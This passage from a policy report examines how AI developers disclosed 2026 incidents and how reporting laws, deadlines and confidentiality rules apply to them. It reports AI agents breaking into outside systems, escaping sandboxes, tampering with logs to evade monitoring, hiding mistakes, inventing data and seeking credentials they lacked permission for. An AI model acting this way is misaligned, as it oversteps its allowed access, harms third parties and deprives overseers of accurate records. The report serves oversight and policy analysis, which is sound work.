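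Three of the seven cases were first disclosed by outsiders: Hugging Face, the Australian government and the *Wall Street Journal*. Counting the UK institute, which ran its test but did not build the model, makes four. Anthropic disclosed the other three, and the police spoke publicly about one of them on the day Anthropic's report appeared.

On 16 July, Hugging Face could announce a break-in but not say who was responsible, and OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible, so neither could have given a full account. In the other two cases, the company already knew. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach six weeks before the government announced it, and Google had known about the Gemini incident for about seven weeks.

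Seven cases are too few to support a percentage, and including other events from the year would change the count. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Express Tribune, says companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

### OpenAI's six incidents and its deadlines

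On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a procedure for disclosing future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid their mistakes, invented data, looked for login keys they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites. The earliest incident dated from October 2025. Most had happened where no outsider was likely to see them, and no law required OpenAI to disclose them. Kai Chen, a member of its alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for disclosure.

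Under the procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no fixed number |

An OpenAI employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident can take the matter to senior leaders if the reviewers disagree. OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, though it says it may hold back details for security, to meet legal duties, or to let others fix their systems.

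The procedure is better than anything the other companies had announced in response to these cases, because it gives outsiders a specific target to hold OpenAI to. But every case in the table of incidents involved a third party, so the most serious kind of event will often go on the track without a deadline. If the 12-day target had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had the Medicare breach on record, the public would have heard about it by 28 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. OpenAI also left the breach out of the six incidents it announced on 16 September. There was a case for waiting, because OpenAI had emailed Services Australia only six days before and the agency was still repairing the portal. But a reader of that announcement would have thought that OpenAI had just cleared its backlog.

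### Outside investigators for six days

OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face did not say what data the agents had reached, how long they had been inside or which software they had exploited, as The Record noted at the time. The company gave more detail in a talk at a security conference on 5 August and then in its report of 26 August. In the report, OpenAI names the software, gives the sequence of events almost day by day and admits to the missed alarms. It does not name the unreleased model that did most of the damage or one of the outside services that the agents misused, which appears only as "Organization 1".

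On the same day, three outside researchers published their own analysis. It ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two of the researchers came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own environment, had used the unauthorised message board. The agents had worked together for days on ways to cheat in the test, and some had tried to tamper with logs. The tampering ought to worry anyone who designs a reporting system, because investigators depend on those logs to establish what happened.

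The researchers say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. This is a useful assurance that a company's own report can't give. But OpenAI decided what the researchers would look at. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the work a day later, wrote that OpenAI had defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. The full report goes back only to 26 June, so the investigation doesn't cover the events of May. The public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed then and what they did about it. An inspector with legal powers could have asked for the May records too.

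### Anthropic's reports and the unanswered letter

Anthropic published more often than its rivals, with reports on 30 July, 9 September and 9 October, and described the weaknesses of its own searches in some detail. The October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorted the new cases into four kinds: exploiting a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to escape limits on browsing. Anthropic had also notified the White House and each agency involved.

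The report names none of the affected organisations and gives less detail on each case than usual. Anthropic says the organisations asked for this, and that it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are respectable, but readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" unless an affected organisation comes forward, as the Philadelphia police did.

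A company that reports voluntarily can also choose which questions to answer. In August, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd activity in the test environments before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic's reply did not address this. It repeated the question and also asked whether anyone had kept network logs and whose job it was to read them. OpenAI answered these questions about its own staff in its technical report, and the answers reflected badly on the company.

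### Two accounts of the same test

The 13 November reports by Trajectory Labs, the tester, and Epoch AI, the affected organisation, are a small-scale alternative in which each side published its own account. According to Neely, when Trajectory moved its agents to a copy of Epoch's website, they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. Trajectory also disclosed that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. A company's lawyers would normally remove such a detail, but it is more useful to other testers than most of the technical description because any small firm could make the same mistake. Epoch proposed in its report that firms testing AI should, at a minimum, get consent beforehand, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

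Each organisation could check the other's account, which was not possible in most of the larger cases. The stakes were also lower, because nobody came to harm and neither organisation had a product that could lose customers.

### How much of this was voluntary

The companies disclosed failures before a law forced them to, and they were remarkably open by the standards of the chemical industry in the 1990s. OpenAI published the alarms that its staff had misjudged. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for its own failures and announced that its first search had missed one. The public knows about OpenAI's six September incidents only because OpenAI chose to describe them.

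Much of the openness followed exposure, though. By the time OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems and would probably have identified the company themselves. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of discovery *q* was close to 1. Anthropic made its first announcement nine days after OpenAI's, and OpenAI apologized to Australia after the prime minister's rebuke. Google commented when a newspaper contacted it. Nobody can say how many of these disclosures the companies would have made with less public attention on them.

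The cases that developers announced without an obvious push, OpenAI's six incidents and Anthropic's October batch, were milder than the ones that outsiders exposed. Companies similarly volunteered mostly minor violations under the EPA's self-disclosure policy. Anthropic calls its October cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. Those break-ins are the main exception to the pattern, since Anthropic announced them before any journalist reported them, but Irregular and three competitors were also in a position to know about the fault behind them.

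Every case here became public, usually because it affected someone outside the company who could notice or complain. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in a separate report, and it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

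## Writing the duty to report: definitions, thresholds and deadlines

California and the European Union already had legal duties to report AI incidents in 2026, but none of that year's AI break-ins clearly triggered one, mostly because of how legislators defined a reportable event. New York and Illinois will add their own duties on 1 January 2027.

### Four laws side by side

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that both this law and the New York governor's proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened. New York legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and extended the duty to incidents a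 company reasonably believes have happened. The governor signed the final version, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted a close copy, SB 315, in July.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign as one way to show they comply, sets deadlines in days.

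| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
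| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

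The state deadlines come from AGORA's archived copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois's rules on audits and published safety plans start a year after its other rules.

The EU code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. One reason to set a shorter deadline for a breach than for a death is that a breach may still be spreading.

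The state fines are too small to change the decision in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident. That example used a fine of $1 million, California's maximum, and a fine of $3 million would not change the decision either. The EU's maximum rises with a company's turnover. At a turnover of $1 billion it would be about $30 million, which would raise the example's total for not reporting to 0.5 + 0.1 × (30 + 20) = 5.5 and make reporting the cheaper choice.

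The state fines also don't apply to everyone who has to report. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore be required to report but face no fine if it didn't.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that produced the final text of the state's law, lets the new office write implementing rules and consider reporting requirements beyond those in the statute, such as for information that emerges after an incident. The office opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General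 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office could probably use its rules to get fuller reports, but a rule that widened the definition of an incident would be more open to a legal challenge.

### The Hugging Face test

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results
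- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Some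 summaries give different numbers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), for example, puts New York's threshold at 100 people, but the text that takes effect in January has the same figure as the other two states.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. The incident matches a surprising amount of this definition.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or disputed |
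|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | The agents entered a company that hosts AI models | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control | Casualties or damage on anything like the required scale |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of some of its agents | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Some agents tried to tamper with logs | Whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk |

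The more natural reading is that the harm itself has to be catastrophic, though a lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise in part, so that a smaller harm from the same kind of conduct would count.

The fourth category is a much closer call, because it requires no harm. Tampering with logs is an attempt to get around monitoring. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was apparently testing the agents' hacking skill, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The remaining question is whether the agents' behaviour increased catastrophic risk, which the states provide no way to measure. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to cheat in a test, which is far less serious than killing fifty people. An official could reply that hundreds of agents had coordinated across supposedly separate environments and broken into another company, and that legislators wrote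 the fourth category for behaviour like this.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory threshold. The incident plainly did not qualify on the grounds of death, injury or enormous damage, but the deception category is harder to rule out. The developer first decides whether to file, so when reasonable people can disagree about a definition, a company can usually justify not reporting.

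The duty to report also depends on whether the model was trained with enough computing power. Outsiders can't easily check this for the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI's report does not name it.

The definition also weakens the states' emergency provision. A developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the event must first qualify as a critical safety incident, which in most cases means that someone has already died or been injured. Suppose a frontier developer learned that its agent was running out of control in a hospital's ordering system but had not yet harmed a patient. Unless the agent had also deceived the developer, these laws might not require the developer to warn anyone.

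### Why the EU's answer is unclear

The AI Act's list of harms is broader. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta write that the Hugging Face incident arguably caused none of these. Nobody was physically harmed, and a website that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had to investigate and secure its systems, but that would count as serious harm to property only on a broad reading. The agents might have breached fundamental rights if they had exposed personal data, though Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not.

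The European Commission takes a wider view. Its guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as does the code in setting its five-day deadline. But the guidance is not binding, and signing the code does not change the definition in the Act. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether this test falls into that category, because the agents were supposed to be in a sealed environment but ended up on the internet.

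OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office anyway. The AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which suggests that its officials think the duty applied, or at least want to find out whether it did. Only the EU's courts could settle that question. The possibility of a large fine may have been enough to make OpenAI file a report, though not a very full one.

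### What the White House can require

U.S. federal law does not fill the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the rules that come closest. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. An agent that deceived its developer during a test would normally trigger neither rule. A bill in Congress would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight, which are much closer to what happened in 2026.

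On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that companies already had to report AI incidents, just after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications that Claude filed. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called disclosure and repair a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but did not specify a penalty or a means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as covering any instance of "rogue behavior", which is far broader and vaguer than the states' definition.

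Federal officials normally need authority from Congress to impose a binding duty, and a statement to a news outlet doesn't create one. A company that ignored the directive would risk angering the administration but would not obviously break a law.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system through which AI companies give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and other problems. The list includes both attacks on AI and attacks by AI, so the system will need different questions for each. According to a White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss any new laws or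 rules.

In an interview described in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael also threatened to use executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. These tools include export controls, which limit the foreign customers a company can supply. Export controls have the force of law, and losing foreign customers could cost a developer far more than any state fine. But they are a crude way to enforce a reporting duty, because they would depend on whether officials thought a company was cooperating, rather than on a missed deadline as a state fine would. A developer might reasonably fear that a frank report would trigger the controls.

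The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the same month define terms such as "control incident" and "control near-miss" more carefully, but following them is voluntary. Officials in all three states can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules. If they designated these practices, a developer that chose the substitute and then failed to meet it would violate state law and could face a penalty.

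The present federal guidance might not qualify as a substitute for a state's standard, because a substitute has to be substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal definition of a control incident excludes harm that follows from a user's instructions, such as help with making a biological weapon, while the states' definition includes it. Illinois requires more than the other states. Wilson Sonsini points out that a federal substitute there would also have to match the state's rules on risk assessment and independent audits.

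### Should a near miss be reportable?

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. OpenAI's own account of the warnings its staff saw in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in allows a rough test of this. In the table, each warning is assumed to have been reportable, with a deadline that ran from the day staff saw it.

| Warning inside OpenAI | Report due under a 72-hour rule | Report due under a 15-day rule |
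|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents reach the internet and leave one another messages | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: an alarm goes off during a hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find that agents control a shared software store | 8 July | 20 July |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The threshold mattered more than the deadline, because even the slower rule would have given officials a warning a month earlier, while under the existing definition even the shortest deadline would not have produced one. The table's assumption that OpenAI's staff would have recognised these events as reportable is optimistic, although a list of reportable events might have helped them.

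The usual objection to a low threshold is that it floods the host body with trivial reports. In Anthropic's search for incidents, filters flagged 9.2 million transcripts without finding another case as serious as the four it already knew about. If every suspicious transcript were reportable, no government office could cope. Even with fewer reports to review, the NRC missed the pattern in them before Three Mile Island.

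Penalties would make over-reporting worse. A fine too small to force out an embarrassing report may still be large enough to bring in hundreds of harmless ones, because filing a harmless report is almost no burden to a company. Its lawyers would advise it to file whenever there was any doubt.

Volume can be manageable, however. NASA processes its aviation reports for about $24 each. An AI report would probably take longer to read, but even at $1,000 each, 2,000 reports a year would cost $2 million, less than NASA spends on its reports. The harder problem is deciding which ones deserve attention. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, says that the state's early decisions about how to triage incident information will shape how it manages AI risk for years. It also calls on California to make sure that enough information about serious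 incidents reaches the government.

A fixed list of events would help on both counts. The NRC's rules name the plant conditions that require a call, so nuclear operators don't have to estimate the chance of a meltdown first. An AI list might include an agent that obtains a password nobody gave it, reaches a network it was supposed to be cut off from, alters its own logs, or acts on the systems of an outside organisation. An engineer could check each of these without judging whether catastrophic risk had "materially increased". The list would cover the pharmacy agent that found the password to the live ordering system, even though a technician stopped it in time.

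Developers could report less serious near misses as a periodic count. Large developers in all three states will already have to send officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They could include the count with those summaries.

### Tests and internal use

All seven of the main cases from 2026 happened in training or testing, so a duty limited to products on sale would have covered none of them. The state laws do not have that limit. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its use, and the reporting forms must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But in practice the injury requirement excludes most laboratory incidents, because fewer people are exposed to a model that has no customers.

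The states have good reason to exempt tests. Developers test whether models will lie or cheat by tempting them to. When a model does, the test has worked, and a duty to report every such result would burden the developers that test most carefully. GovAI nevertheless recommends including incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

Legislators could reconcile these positions by exempting behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as its effects stayed inside the test. A model's lies to its testers in a sealed environment would then not need to be reported. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would, because the tip went through a real form. So would the break-ins caused by Irregular's misconfigured tests, whether or not the models treated the companies they attacked as imaginary.

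### A quick notice and a full report

Setting a deadline means choosing when the clock starts and how much a company has to know when it stops. California's clock starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which leaves some room to argue that an event is still under investigation. In New York and Illinois, knowing facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the clock. This would have mattered in the Medicare case if the breach had been reportable. Counting from 12 August, when OpenAI had the breach on record, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August and a 15-day rule by 27 August, but the Australian agency did not hear about it until 10 September.

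A short deadline is reasonable only if the report can be short, and the three states allow short reports. A developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend the report if it learns more, but none of the states requires a full account later. An official might therefore receive two paragraphs within 72 hours and never learn the cause.

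A developer that signs the EU code should also update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Operators of American nuclear plants similarly telephone within hours and explain the cause in writing about two months later. A host body without enforcement powers could design its own forms this way, with a first notice that takes ten minutes to fill in and a second report once the company understands what happened, though it would have to follow up with companies itself to get the second report.

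### Beyond the frontier developers

In the pharmacy case, the hospital and the company that sold it the agent would have no duty to report under any of the state laws, unless the seller also trained a frontier model. The model's developer would have to report only if the model was large enough and someone was injured. If the seller had built its agent on an open model, whose weights anyone can download and run, the developer might never hear about the incident.

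In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a reporting threshold based on training compute leaves out a large part of the danger. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They also note that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, many of them able to browse the web or control a computer. A compute threshold does not account for what an agent has permission to do, and a more efficient model may fall below it without being less capable.

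Matias and Zhang would base the duty to report on an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where it operates, and extend it to everyone involved in deploying an AI system. That would cover the pharmacy's agent, because it could act by itself in a system that patients depend on. It would also require reports from thousands of hospitals, banks and shops, most of which have no AI safety staff and might not know whether a fault lay in the model, the agent or their own settings.

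A voluntary channel is probably the better place to start with these users. All three states already let members of the public report critical safety incidents, though officials only "may" review those reports and must review the ones from developers. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports easier to file, which a host body can do without legal powers, and agreeing on common standards for them. If a hospital filled in the same short form as a frontier developer, its report could help show that one fault was appearing in many places.

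### GovAI's list without the powers

GovAI addressed its seven recommendations to governments that can pass laws. It argues that existing regimes do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. For the Hugging Face incident, a host body that can only persuade could carry out some of the recommendations more fully than others.

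| Recommendation | Relevance to Hugging Face | What a host body could do without powers |
|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | OpenAI's staff saw warnings from late May | Ask for them and publish a list of examples |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The break-in happened during a test | Accept such reports from the start |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, on terms OpenAI set | Investigate by invitation |
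| Make it easier to trace agents to their operator | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible | Propose a technical standard |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Some agents tried to tamper with logs | Publish a standard for logs |
| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | OpenAI had little reason to report its May warnings | Promise confidentiality, within the limits of existing law |
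| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share the lessons | Other developers also run agents in test environments | Ask for plans and report on progress |

The first two are easy for a host body, since it can define its own forms. The lack of powers weakens independent investigation most, because a developer that invites investigators can also decide which weeks they look at. Persuasion may work better for data retention, because developers need logs for their own investigations and a standard would tell them what to keep before they know which records will matter. Data retention is also the most urgent of the seven for a body that expects to gain powers later, since an inspector who arrives in 2028 cannot recover logs that a company deleted in 2026.

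## Protecting the report and the person or company that files it

If the company that sold the pharmacy its agent decides to send a host body a full account of the deleted orders, its lawyers will want to know who else might read it and what those readers could do with it. Companies have long worried about this in cybersecurity. Fischer (2015), in *Statement of Eric A. Fischer*, told Congress that the barriers to sharing information about attacks included legal restrictions, fear of liability and misuse, the protection of trade secrets, and a tradition of secrecy among security staff.

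The table sets out who could use a candid AI report against its author in the United States, and who could prevent it.

| Who could use the report | What a federal agency can promise by itself | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Not to use the report in its own enforcement cases | Stopping other agencies and the states from using it |
| A prosecutor | The Justice Department can decline to bring a federal case | Immunity, or a ban on using the report as evidence |
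| A plaintiff in a lawsuit | Very little, beyond keeping no names | A privilege that keeps the report out of court |
| Anyone who makes a freedom-of-information request | To treat the report as confidential business information, if a court agrees | An explicit exemption |
| A competitor | To remove trade secrets before sharing the report | Protection from private antitrust suits when companies share reports directly |
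| The author's employer | To keep the author's name secret | A ban on retaliation and on contracts that forbid reporting |

A government host body could offer most of the protections in the middle column in its first year, but an agency's promise binds only that agency. The FAA backed NASA's promises to pilots, and a host body without enforcement powers would likewise need written commitments from regulators and prosecutors.

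The federal freedom-of-information law doesn't apply to a private charity, but a court can still order it to hand over its files. Its best defence is to have little to hand over, and NASA returns the identification strip for the same reason. This works less well for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that it's easier to guess which one filed a report.

### What the courts let an agency keep secret

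The leading case on secrecy for voluntary reports arose from the nuclear industry's exchange of incident reports. INPO, the industry's safety body, gave its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency not pass them on. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information.

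Under a 1974 decision, a company's information was confidential only if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The second ground was hard to argue for power companies that did not compete with one another. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that companies had to supply, but created an easier one for information they volunteered. An agency could withhold a voluntary report if the company would not customarily release that kind of information to the public, and INPO's reports met this test.

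The group had also argued that the NRC could have demanded the reports. The court answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way would disclose the most to the public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented because judges would no longer check whether a company's custom of secrecy was reasonable.

The Supreme Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required.

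A host body should therefore give its assurance in writing before the first report arrives. The new test treats voluntary and compulsory reports alike, so companies no longer gain much secrecy by volunteering. Since 2016, Congress has also allowed agencies to withhold information only if they can foresee harm from releasing it or another law forbids its release. Courts have disagreed about how much this requirement adds for business information. A developer relying on these cases would have a good argument for secrecy but no guarantee.

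A legislature can guarantee confidentiality by statute. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so neither the company nor the agency has to show that such information is customarily kept private. But SB 53 gives no immunity to a company that reports, and the attorney general can still enforce the law against it.

Exempting a report from freedom-of-information requests also doesn't protect it in a lawsuit. A patient who sues the pharmacy's supplier can ask the supplier for its copy of the report, even if the agency withholds the agency's copy.

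### A stronger secrecy rule from the offshore industry

Offshore oil companies have stronger protection under the law on official statistics. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the US offshore regulator wanted companies to report near misses. They had little reason to confide in the agency that inspects and fines them, so the regulator asked the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to run a reporting scheme called SafeOCS.

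The bureau collects the reports under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress first passed in 2002. If an agency promises to use information only for statistics, the law forbids it to release that information in identifiable form for any other purpose without the supplier's consent. The offshore regulator can't see who reported, a journalist can't obtain the report, and a subpoena can't force its release. A bureau employee who deliberately breaks the rule risks five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

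In 2016 the regulator also began requiring companies to report failures of the equipment that prevents well blowouts, and it sent those reports to the bureau under the same protection. A legal duty to report can evidently coexist with near-total secrecy.

Because this law already exists, a federal statistical agency could use it for AI incidents without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law, although it would need money and people who understand the reports. The drawback is that the law covers only statistical uses. The agency can publish counts and trends, but a warning that a particular pharmacy agent can read a live password would identify the seller. The form could ask the company to consent in advance to urgent warnings that identify it.

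A second problem is that there are few frontier developers. Dozens of companies drill offshore, so a table of failures reveals little about any one of them. But if a table showed that one frontier developer had lost control of its agents that quarter, its competitors could probably guess which one.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress tried to protect voluntary reports more broadly in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Karp, 2016) explains that the Act allows companies to monitor and defend their own systems, and protects them when they share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with governments or one another. The shared information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege, which protects material such as a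 company's correspondence with its lawyers. The Act also protects companies from being sued for sharing, including under antitrust law.

The Act also restricts how officials can use the information. According to Cadwalader's *President Obama Signs Cybersecurity Act of 2015 to Encourage Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, the government can use it for cybersecurity and for certain criminal investigations, including those into threats of death, serious economic harm, fraud or identity theft. Regulators generally can't use it to punish a company's lawful activities, so the Act protects companies more from regulators than from prosecutors.

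The liability protection covers only the sharing of information about a breach. If criminals steal a hospital's records, nobody can successfully sue the hospital for telling the government how they got in, but patients can still sue it for failing to secure the records.

How well the Act covers an AI incident depends on whether somebody tried to get around a computer system's security. The break-in at Hugging Face fits well, so Hugging Face could share the intruder's methods, and OpenAI could probably share the flaws its agents had exploited. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police fits badly because it went through a form open to anyone, and a chatbot's dangerous medical advice does not fit at all. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, said the existing definitions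 could cover much of what is needed for AI. He would still like Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

Reports conflict on whether the Act is still in force. Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it several times through short-term spending bills, with gaps between them. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) states that the protections lapsed in January, but omits the later renewals. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the September spending package moved the end date to 11 December. The Act was therefore in force on 8 December 2026, when the House released another stopgap bill that would extend it (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get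 a brief reprieve under House spending*).

The Act remains on short renewals because of a dispute that has little to do with its content. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long extension unless it includes a provision against government pressure on social media companies. Daniel had not seen much change in sharing among existing participants but thought the uncertainty might have put off new ones. That is a concern for any similar AI law, since almost every company would be a new participant.

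### Whom the relief of late 2026 covers

At a meeting on 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to get companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy suppliers, to voluntarily report cyberattacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. In an account published by The Express Tribune, a government spokesperson listed this separately from Emil Michael's work on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

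By contrast, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents, and presents this as a reversal of October's threats. Emergent, which sells software for building apps, dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also calls it the Thursday meeting. Its account of a 12-month period was close to the policy that followed, but its claim about who benefits has weaker support.

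Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that the White House set out the policy in a memo dated 7 December. The memo told agencies to review their rules on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting" and to take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing. Stan adds that agencies are to spend 12 months on this, that the policy covers incidents companies have no duty to disclose, and that companies remain responsible for fixing what they report. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, addressed the memo to the owners of critical infrastructure "and other sectors" in a statement quoted in The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (2026).

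The memo therefore applies mainly to companies that suffer cyberattacks or find security flaws. AI developers can fit those descriptions, and one whose model weights were stolen would have as good a claim to relief as a hacked bank. A developer has a weaker claim when its own AI causes the incident.

| Incident | Would the December relief plausibly apply? |
|---|---|
| Thieves steal a developer's model weights | Yes, as a cyberattack on the developer |
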